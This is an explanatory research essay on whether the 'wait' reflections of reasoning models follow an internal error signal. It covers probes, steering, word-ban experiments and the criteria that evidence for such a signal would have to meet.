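# Does a Reasoning Model's "Wait" Follow a Detected Error? Tests on Internal States

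## What is a reflection, and why is its wording weak evidence of a detected error?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they give an answer. They often question, recheck or reverse something they have just written. A passage in which they do this is a reflection, and the word or phrase that usually opens it ("wait", "hmm", "let me check") is a reflection marker. Readers tend to take the marker as a sign that the model has found an error. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that some automated heuristics for measuring a model's uncertainty also count these words as doubt.

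The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints part of the model's response to a competition question that asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$ for $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and starts with the same step, squaring both sides.

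The model may have written "wait" because its internal state carried an error signal, a representation that varies with whether the latest step is wrong, and this signal made the word likely. Or the reflection may have been imitated, triggered by wording, position or habit without any error signal. The trace is weak evidence for either explanation. The algebra before "wait" is correct, and the restart opens with the same move. But squaring can add false roots, so a careful solver would have a reason to pause at that equation, and the printed trace has gaps that could hide a real mistake.

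### How a model comes to write "wait"

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that real text becomes more probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. This objective does not mention errors. It makes "wait" probable wherever "wait" tends to come next in text of that kind. If the word mostly follows mistakes in the training text, a model can lower its loss by representing whether a step is mistaken. If the word mostly follows finished calculations, right or wrong, recognising a finished calculation will do. So next-token prediction could produce either kind of reflection, depending on the data and on what the model finds easiest to learn.

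Many developers add mid-training, a later stage that keeps the same objective but uses more carefully selected data, which may include worked reasoning. These stages produce a base model, which developers can turn into a reasoning model in two main ways.

Trace fine-tuning, also called distillation, trains a model further, with supervision, on reasoning text, usually from another reasoning model. The student model learns by imitation to write "wait" where its teacher wrote it. This takes very little data. Kou and colleagues took a small mathematical model that almost never used the word and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences open with "Wait". Afterwards it wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens.

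Zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no traces to copy first. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and gave each a reward $r_i$ by fixed rules, for a correct final answer and for the required format. They then compared each response with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

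with $G = 16$. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and during the run the use of "wait" in reflections suddenly increased. Guo and colleagues called this an "aha moment" and presented it as reasoning that the model had developed by itself.

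This report is why people took up the question, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning discovered error-checking because error-checking works. That explanation seemed natural because nobody had shown the model a reflective trace in that training run or rewarded it for reflecting. However, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found "wait" and "Aha" already in the output of the base model from which DeepSeek had started. They also spell out that every token in a response shares the response's single score $A_i$, so a "wait" that changed nothing in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

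The released DeepSeek-R1 is even harder to interpret because its training mixes the two routes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes the stages. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on collected reasoning text, some of it from R1-Zero with human corrections, and then applied reinforcement learning. It then started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, and applied a last round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's output. Much of the research on reflection uses these distilled models, which could have learned to write "Wait" by imitating that output.

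### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of numbers that serves as input to the next layer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state, so something in the hidden states leads to every "wait", even an imitated one. Researchers dispute whether whatever leads to "wait" also tracks error.

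Researchers look for signs of a detected error with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. In its simplest form it computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe for wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.8, for example, ranks the wrong answer higher in 80% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

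A good probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a direction $v$ to the hidden states with strength $\alpha$ while the model generates, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, or they remove the direction. If $v$ separates wrong steps from right ones, and adding it makes "wait" more frequent, then $v$ has some kind of causal link to the word. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another, for instance from a solution with a mistake into the same solution without it, to test whether the reflection appears there too.

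### What reflections do after an answer

Tests on internal states would be unnecessary if the text of a reflection revealed its cause. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to study reflections from text alone. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every line in which a response stated a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of 426 such marks. Kang and colleagues then treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and sorted the reflections by whether the answer changed and whether it was right.

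Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models stated more candidate answers on easy problem sets than on hard ones.

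That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that errors drive reflection, since errors are rarer on easy problems. But the method somewhat exaggerates the difference between easy and hard problems. On hard problems the models do more work before stating any answer, and the method doesn't count a "wait" that occurs during that work.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence about what triggers reflection than it looks. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and the model rechecks every first answer. Then at least 80% of those rechecks cannot correct anything, whatever triggered them. A reflection that leaves a wrong answer in place also counts as confirmatory, even if an error signal triggered it and the repair failed. To test the trigger, we would need to compare how often reflection follows wrong answers with how often it follows right ones, and the shares of confirmatory and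 corrective reflections don't provide that comparison. They do show that a reader who sees a reasoning model recheck a finished answer should not conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

Individual traces also show that a model can write "Wait" without finding an error. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a distilled model calculating the coefficient of $x^2y^6$ in $\left(\frac{3}{5}x - \frac{y}{2}\right)^8$. The model multiplies the factors, writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps", decides that the steps are correct and correctly answers $\frac{63}{400}$. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and family gets the same answer without stopping to check.

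### What happens without the words

If models need "wait" to reason well, banning it should lower their accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They listed frequent reflection words from 32 runs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, found every token in each model's vocabulary that contained one of them, and forced the scores of those tokens so low during generation that the model would almost never produce them. The list goes well beyond "wait" and "hmm" and includes "but", "however", "maybe", "check", "again" and "now". The table gives accuracy in per cent on three mathematics competitions, without and with the ban. AMC 2023 is the easiest of the three.

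| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.25 → 95.50 | 73.33 → 71.33 | 66.67 → 68.00 | −16% to −31% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.00 → 96.00 | 70.00 → 69.33 | 59.33 → 62.67 | −23% to −28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.50 → 96.67 | 81.33 → 83.33 | 66.67 → 64.44 | −13% to −16% |

Wang and colleagues ran each of the 30 problems in an AIME set five times, so a two-point difference is three answers out of 150. The small gains and losses are best read as no clear change, but the responses got shorter throughout.

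These three models had all been trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 models, which Qwen had distilled, did worse under the same ban. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and by more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the reflection words to structure their reasoning. That seems plausible, but the drop could also come from the models' smaller size (4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion) or from banning "but" and "however", which also removes much ordinary argument.

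The table leaves open whether something internal lies behind the words, because the ban removes vocabulary and checking can go on without it. In one response that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B under the ban still rejected a false root after factoring and tested its solution in both original equations. An error signal could therefore be the normal cause of "wait" even if the model can correct itself in other terms when the word is unavailable. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning leaves models with too low a threshold for reflecting, which is compatible with a real signal that fires too easily. A trace without a marker may also contain a detected error.

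### A useful habit looks the same

Imitated reflection can still be useful, which makes it hard to distinguish in the text from reflection that follows a detected error. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so rechecking helps a little. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not penalize length, so writing "wait" after every answer and rechecking the work could have increased the reward even if the model could not tell which answers were doubtful.

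Reflective text can also persist for reasons unrelated to correction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from the reflections themselves. They also varied the share of training solutions that contained a real correction from none to all. The models learned to write reflections, but their chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 4 to 6% whatever the share.

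Even when a reflection corrects an error, its wording doesn't show whether the model had detected the error before it wrote "wait". A response might give a wrong answer, continue with "wait, let me check", recompute a product and replace the answer. The model must have registered a discrepancy at some point, but perhaps only when the second product differed from the first, several sentences after "wait". A habitual check can therefore catch an error that the model had not suspected. Kou and colleagues note that existing findings are mixed, because reflections are mostly confirmatory but changes of course coincide with shifts in what probes read from the hidden states. Distinguishing a habit from a detected error requires evidence of the model's state just before "wait", which the text of the reflection does not provide.

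## What evidence would show that a reflection follows an internal signal of error?

Suppose a model has just written "17 × 24 = 398", and the next word is "Wait". The product is really 408. One possible chain of causes runs through that mistake:

$$\text{text} \;\to\; \text{error signal} \;\to\; \text{reflection}$$

On this account, the layers that process the line produce a representation that depends on whether the product is right, and this representation makes "wait" more probable. The rival account leaves the mistake out:

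$$\text{text} \;\to\; \text{surface cue} \;\to\; \text{reflection}$$

In this case, the layers respond to a visible feature of the text, such as a line ending in an equals sign and a number, and "wait" becomes probable because it often followed such lines in the training text.

Small edits to the line "17 × 24 = 398" would show whether "wait" follows the error or a surface cue such as the equals sign. Changing 398 to 408 removes the error and barely alters the look of the line, so "wait" should become rarer if it follows the error and stay as frequent if it follows the cue. Rewriting the line as "the product of 17 and 24 comes to 398" keeps the error but removes the equals sign. In that case, "wait" should stay as frequent if it follows the error and become rarer if it follows the cue.

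Both explanations involve hidden states, and the model computes every hidden state from the text, so the explanations differ in which computation triggers the reflection.

A representation should count as an error signal only if it still varies with whether the answer is wrong among texts that share the same surface features. For example, if answers with long decimals are wrong more often, a representation of long decimals also varies with whether the answer is wrong, but few people would call that detecting an error. An error signal and surface features can also both lead to reflection in one model, in which case the useful result is how much each contributes.

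### A borderline case: comparing digits

Some mechanisms are hard to classify even on the stricter reading. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small instruction-tuned models judge solutions to simple addition problems. A typical solution adds 5 and 8 and then states how many apples Jane has. The model has to complete a sentence about whether the solution is valid. The models can often catch the error when the sum is given as 13 but the last line says Jane has 16 apples. Their average accuracy on pairs of one faulty and one correct solution ranged from about 59% to 99%.

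Bertolazzi and colleagues traced these verdicts to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads respond when the digits of the sum match the digits of the final answer. This suggests that the models can miss an error that appears in both places, as when a solution claims that 5 + 8 = 16 and then gives Jane 16 apples. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of such pairs correctly, although all four models could compute the sum every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that the heads affect the verdict. When they copied the activations of six of the heads from a solution with mismatched digits, they could largely control the model's verdict.

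The models seem to miss these errors because they compare the digits before they compute the correct sum. The comparison happens in their middle layers, but a probe can read the correct sum only from higher layers. Adding the hidden state from layer 22 back into layer 1 improved Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the consistent errors by around 81%.

These heads respond to a real mistake, not just to particular wording. However, the mistake they detect is a disagreement between two written numbers, and they don't compare either number with the true sum. A claim that a model "has an error signal" should therefore specify which errors it detects. The experiment also asked the models for a verdict, so it doesn't show whether such heads ever lead a model to write "wait" unprompted.

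### Difficulty, changes of answer and doubt

Other internal quantities correlate with error. Difficulty is probably the most troublesome, because models get hard problems wrong more often and represent difficulty before they write anything. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) recovered difficulty scores with linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the same point, before the first token of the answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted whether the answer would be right. Their predictions cannot have relied on a detected error, because no answer existed yet.

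Controlling for difficulty is hard because problems that are hard for people may not be hard for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that human difficulty was easier to predict from hidden states than the model's own success rate, and that the gap grew at higher reasoning settings in GPT-OSS. Problems matched on human ratings could therefore still differ in how hard they are for the model.

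Difficulty can also produce a trend over time that might be mistaken for growing doubt. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a correctness probe became less accurate further into the reasoning because reasoning on the easy questions had already ended, leaving the hard ones. Among questions of similar difficulty, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant.

The cleanest way to rule out difficulty as an explanation is to compare two attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this on logic puzzles with a model of 2.6 billion parameters. A probe scored each attempt from its first 48 tokens, before the model had stated any answer. In 74% of pairs, the attempt that later succeeded got the higher score, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The result rests on only 73 pairs.

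The model's belief about the final answer can also be mistaken for a signal of error. This belief can change without an error, for example when a correct step rules out an early guess. A model can also make a slip while favouring the right final answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) located the point in each trace where the probability of the answer jumps, and found "wait" both before and after it. Before the jump, the word tends to open a new line of thought ("Wait, but in this case"). After the jump, it tends to open a check ("Wait, but let me double-check"). A "wait" near a change of favoured answer may therefore be unrelated to any error.

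A reflection may also follow uncertainty rather than a detected error. A model that has narrowed a problem down to two candidates and picked one has reason for doubt even if it picked correctly. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes this difference in people. Those who make hard perceptual judgements are sometimes unsure whether they were right but rarely certain that they were wrong. In easy tasks under time pressure, people usually know when they have made a mistake and are very rarely unsure.

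### First-order and second-order confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) uses a model of decision-making to make the difference between doubt and error detection precise. An observer has to say whether a stimulus is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The observer receives a sample $X_{\text{act}}$ from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if the sample is positive. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct.

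In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same sample as the answer. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}},$$

which never falls below 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, a weak sample of −0.2 leads to the answer "left" with a confidence of 0.6. The observer can be unsure, but can never conclude that "left" was probably wrong, because evidence for "right" would have changed the answer itself.

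To detect an error, the observer needs information that did not determine the answer. Suppose a second, independent sample of 1.5 arrives after the observer has said "left". The combined evidence then favours "right", and confidence in "left" drops to about 0.07. Fleming and Daw call this case postdecisional. In their more general second-order system, a separate evaluation uses its own sample $X_{\text{conf}}$ and the answer given, without direct access to $X_{\text{act}}$. The two samples may be correlated. If they are equally noisy, the system detects fewer errors as the correlation approaches 1, where it becomes a first-order system again.

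For a language model, the natural first-order score is the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction this way. A second-order score would come from a further computation over the finished answer, and could indicate an error even when the model had produced that answer with high probability. The architecture allows this, since the hidden states at later tokens can draw on the whole answer.

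If low first-order confidence makes "wait" likely, the reflection isn't imitated, because its trigger is a property of the model's own computation. But the model may be uncertain without ever having represented its answer as wrong. A low first-order score can still point to an actual slip, because reasoning models usually sample their tokens and so sometimes write one they had rated improbable.

### What the model learned and how it learned it

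The claim that a model learned to detect errors is separate from the claim that reinforcement learning taught it to, though people often treat them as one. Pretraining could produce reflection that follows detected errors or reflection that only follows certain phrases, and so could fine-tuning on a teacher model's reasoning traces. If the teacher wrote "wait" after errors, the student might learn to detect the errors, or only the phrases that tended to accompany them. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen either habit.

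Kou and colleagues studied where models get the word "wait". In 18 zero-RL runs on base models that did not use it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. By contrast, when developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, also starting from base models that did not use the word, 13 used it afterwards. This is fairly strong evidence that models usually learn the word from training data.

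The origin of a model's "wait" doesn't show what triggers it. A student model could inherit the word along with a working error signal, and reinforcement learning could attach an inherited "wait" to a signal that the base model already had. Changes in how often a model writes "wait" don't show what triggers it either. During zero-RL of the open model OLMo-3, which already used the word, the rate rose from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand tokens. The model may have become better at detecting errors, or just more likely to write "wait".

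### Four requirements

To show that reflections follow an error signal, researchers would need evidence that:

1. the signal is present before the marker;
2. it predicts the marker better than the surface of the text does;
3. changing the signal, with the text fixed, changes how often the marker appears;
4. changing the surface cues, with the signal fixed, does not.

Requiring the signal to come before "wait" excludes signals that the reflection itself produced. Once "wait" is in the text, the model computes every later hidden state partly from that word, and after a recheck those states may also contain the recheck's result. But other signals also come before "wait", including signals of difficulty and of whatever makes the word probable. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of features in the preceding hidden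 states that promote or suppress "wait". They linked these features to restarting, recalling knowledge and expressing uncertainty, as well as to double-checking. A feature can therefore come before "wait", and even help cause it, without being an error signal.

The comparison with the text needs a baseline $B$, which might include word counts, the length of the response and the position in it. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides the standard method. One probe gets only the baseline, another gets the baseline plus the hidden states $h$, and the quantity of interest is the improvement

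$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h).$$

Here $Y$ is whether a marker follows, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that a chosen class of probes $\mathcal V$, such as linear ones, can reach. If the improvement is zero, the hidden states add nothing that such a probe can use. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends dividing this gain by the difference between how much the full input determines about the target and how much the baseline does. Otherwise a small gain over a strong baseline looks like a failure.

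The model computes its hidden states from the text, so in principle they can't allow better predictions than the text itself. Whether a probe outperforms a text-based predictor therefore depends on how capable that predictor is. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to read the same 48 tokens as the probe, and it predicted correctness about as well. The probe may have picked up on wording, or both methods may have found the same error, since a language model can notice a mistake in a proof it reads. The ideal baseline would be good at recognising wording cues but poor at mathematics. Even that baseline would account only for the cues it can recognise, and a signal that outperforms it may still predict "wait" without causing it.

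Researchers can test whether the model uses the signal for reflection by changing it directly, through steering or activation patching. If the marker rate doesn't change, the model may compute the signal without using it for reflection, or it may hold the same information at another token or layer that the intervention missed. A positive result is also ambiguous, because the added direction may carry a surface cue along with the error, or may raise the probability of "wait" in any context. Researchers should at least compare it with random directions of the same size.

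The last requirement tests the cue chain itself. A researcher could reword a wrong step, change its format or move it elsewhere in the response, then count the markers again. Rewording can disturb the error signal, so the researcher has to measure the signal again or patch in the hidden state from the original wording. No finite set of rewordings covers every possible cue. The test should not require wording to have no effect at all, since the two chains can coexist. If wording had a small effect and the signal had a large one, the result would still favour the error chain.

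### Two invented models

An invented example shows why a good probe is not enough. Models A and B each give 1,000 wrong and 1,000 right answers, and both write "wait" after 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. In both models, 75% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones contain an awkward fraction.

Model A writes "wait" in response to an internal error signal. The signal comes on after 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, whether or not the answer contains a fraction. The model writes "wait" 80% of the time when the signal is on and never when it is off. Model B has no such signal and responds to fractions, which appear in 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. It writes "wait" 80% of the time when the answer contains a fraction and never when it doesn't. Both models therefore write "wait" at a rate of $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ after wrong answers and $0.25 \times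 0.8 = 0.2$ after right ones.

Suppose we train a correctness probe on each model. In model B, the probe can use the representation of the fraction. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, the chance that only the wrong one has a fraction is $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. The chance that both or neither have one is 0.375, and the probe ranks those pairs correctly half the time. Its AUROC is $0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75$, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe that reads the error signal in model A also scores 0.75, by the same arithmetic. The results so far don't distinguish the models, but sorting the answers by whether they contain a fraction does.

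| Answers | Number | Model A writes "wait" | Model B writes "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with fraction | 750 | 450 (60%) | 600 (80%) |
| Right, with fraction | 250 | 50 (20%) | 200 (80%) |
| Wrong, no fraction | 250 | 150 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right, no fraction | 750 | 150 (20%) | 0 (0%) |

Among answers that look the same, model A still writes "wait" three times as often after wrong answers as after right ones, while model B writes it equally often after both.

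Sorting works only if somebody thinks of the right cue, and someone who sorted by length might never notice the fractions. Editing the answers is a more direct test. Writing a correct 5 as 35/7 adds a fraction without adding an error. This raises model B's rate from 0% to 80% and leaves model A's at 20%. Correcting a wrong answer while keeping a fraction in it lowers model A's rate from 60% to 20% and leaves model B's at 80%.

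Steering can mislead in model B, where the probe direction represents the fraction. Adding that direction to the hidden states makes "wait" more frequent even though the text hasn't changed, so a researcher who hadn't controlled for fractions would report a causal error signal. To avoid this mistake, the same direction has to meet all four requirements. Model B's direction fails because it no longer predicts correctness once the answers are matched on fractions, and because adding a fraction to the text changes the marker rate.

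### Why higher accuracy is weak proof

Getting more answers right with reflection is only weak evidence that a model detects errors. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a gain requires little. In its simplified setting, a problem takes $n$ steps, and each step the model proposes is right with probability $\mu$. The model then accepts or rejects the step. It rejects a right step with probability $e_-$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $e_+$. After a rejection, it tries the same step again. A single accepted wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

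Without any checking, accuracy is $\mu^n$. With checking and unlimited attempts, the probability that an accepted step is right becomes

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+},$$

and accuracy is this number to the power $n$. Rearranging shows that checking does at least as well as not checking exactly when $e_- + e_+ \le 1$. A checker that rejects steps at random has $e_- + e_+ = 1$, whatever its rate of rejection, so anything better than random raises accuracy.

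The fraction-following model B meets this condition easily. Suppose it applies its habit to every step, and after each "wait" it discards the step and retries it. Then $e_- = 0.2$ and $e_+ = 0.4$. With ten steps and $\mu = 0.9$, accuracy rises from 35% to 58%, and the model attempts about 13 steps instead of 10. Model A would gain the same amount. The improvement shows that the rejections are correlated with errors, but a surface cue can also produce this correlation.

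Yu and colleagues also trained very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles while marking each step as correct or incorrect. Reinforcement learning made the multiplication models more accurate on the kinds of problems they had trained on. But the models also rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones, so their checking became more lenient without becoming more discerning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts in training, which needless rejections use up. Checking became frequent when training used a higher sampling temperature, which makes the steps more varied, but stayed rare at the ordinary temperature.

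Training on reflection can help even when the model doesn't reflect. After learning to verify steps, the smaller multiplication models got better at proposing them, including in tests with verification switched off. This fits what Kang and colleagues found in much larger models, where training on reflective text mostly improved the first answer.

These small transformers write check marks rather than "wait", and real models don't have unlimited attempts. Yu and colleagues show that the condition on false rejections becomes stricter if a rejected attempt is also a sign that the model handles the problem badly. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a newer theory of reflection, makes the similarly modest assumption that reflection locates early mistakes with non-negligible probability. In both theories, the benefit comes from the verdict at the end of a check, regardless of what prompted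 the check.

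## Can the correctness of an answer be read from hidden states before "wait" appears?

If an error signal triggers "wait", it must already be present when the model finishes the faulty answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about correctness around that point. They studied five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B.

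They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained one of seven expressions, including "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" and "to confirm". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted any answer that each chunk reached and compared it with the known solution. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398", then a paragraph that begins "Wait" and gets 408, then one that begins "To confirm" and gets 408 again. Gemini would label the answer in the first of these three chunks wrong and the other two right.

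The probe reads the final layer's hidden state $e$ at the last token of each chunk and computes

$$p = \sigma(\text{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2),$$

the estimated probability that the chunk's answer is right. The researchers also tried probes without the middle layer, which are linear, and chose a linear one for more than half of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. In the example, the first reading comes just after "398" and just before "Wait", which is where an error signal should be.

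Some readings come later than that, because Zhang and colleagues merged each chunk that contained no answer with the nearest chunk that did. If the model had written "Wait, is that right?" and then tried another approach without reaching an answer, this text could have ended up in the same chunk as 398. The probe would then read a state computed after "Wait".

### How well the probe works

Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH), the harder AIME problems and multiple-choice logic puzzles (KnowLogic). They report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, but their table has 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the logic puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored above 0.9 on AIME, though that figure is rather uncertain because it is based on 104 chunks from only 25 problems.

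The table shows the AUROCs for the Llama model when the probe was trained on one problem set and tested on another.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on mathematics were only slightly better than guessing on logic, partly because correctness is hard to read on these puzzles. Even the probe trained on them reached only 0.67. The logic probe, however, did about as well on AIME as a probe trained on AIME, which scored 0.80. Transfer can also fail within mathematics. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on GSM8K. The probes may therefore rely on features that accompany correctness in some kinds of problems but not others.

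The scores were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's score and the share of its answers that were right. Zhang and colleagues describe their errors as below 0.1, but the errors in their table range from 0.01 to 0.14. Calibration often got much worse when a probe moved to a new problem set. The logic probe that ranked AIME answers so well had an error of 0.31 on them.

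Good calibration is weak evidence of an error signal. If 77% of answers are right, a probe that gives every answer a score of 0.77 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can also mislead. The QwQ-32B probe was 83% accurate on GSM8K, but it labelled almost every answer as right. AUROC is more useful because a probe that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of only 0.5.

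### Predicting an answer that isn't written yet

The same probing method can also predict correctness before the end of a chunk. For the Llama model on MATH, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the states at the end of each paragraph, labeling each state by whether the next answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the answer. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

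These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because 77% of the chunks in this model's training data had a right answer. Always predicting "right" would probably come close to the peak accuracy and beat the 65% at the 10% position. The probe was trained with extra weight on one of the two classes, which can lower its accuracy even when it still ranks answers usefully. Zhang and colleagues also plot the AUROC, which measures this ranking, and it rises towards the answer too.

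A more serious problem with treating this as foresight is that the "upcoming" answer has often been in the text for some time. The test traces had about seven chunks per problem, and Kang and colleagues found that most rechecks confirm the previous answer. In the example, a probe reading the start of the "To confirm" chunk could predict a right answer because 408 is already in the text. Results for first answers alone would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues pool them with the repeats.

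### Models keep going after right answers

If low internal confidence were the main trigger for reflection, a model should usually stop reasoning once the probe is confident. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting off the Llama model's reasoning on MATH as soon as the probe's score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and it used 24% fewer. Without the cutoff, then, the model kept reasoning well after its hidden states indicated a right answer.

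This is evidence against a close link between the probed information and reflection. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* supports the same conclusion without a correctness probe. Wang and Zhu (2026) cut traces short and let the models continue freely. Across five model configurations, 52% to 88% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer could already be recovered.

A model could still reflect more often after wrong answers than after right ones, even if it reflects after most right answers. According to the published counts, the Llama model's MATH training traces contain 6,259 chunks from 1,000 problems, and 77% of the chunks have a right answer. Every chunk except the last in a trace is followed by one of the seven expressions. If 88.6% of the last answers were right, as on the test problems, a rough estimate is that the model continued after about 82% of its right answers and 92% of its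 wrong ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but problem difficulty alone might explain it, because hard problems produce both more wrong answers and longer traces.

Zhang and colleagues don't test whether the probe's score predicts which answers are followed by a reflection, and the way they split traces makes this hard to test. Because a marker ends each chunk, the only answers in their data without a reflection after them are the last ones, which differ from the others in position and in how much checking came before. A better design would split the trace at every stated answer and record whether a marker follows.

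The sampling method might also keep a model going when its internal state favours stopping. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports on ByteDance research that attributes this to common sampling methods. If that is right, sampling causes some needless reflections, and the model's tendency to stop may follow its internal confidence more closely than it appears to in the finished traces.

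### An uneven comparison with an ordinary model

Zhang and colleagues also compared the Llama reasoning model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. The instruct model's hidden states gave much worse predictions of correctness on MATH. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the information about correctness in hidden states.

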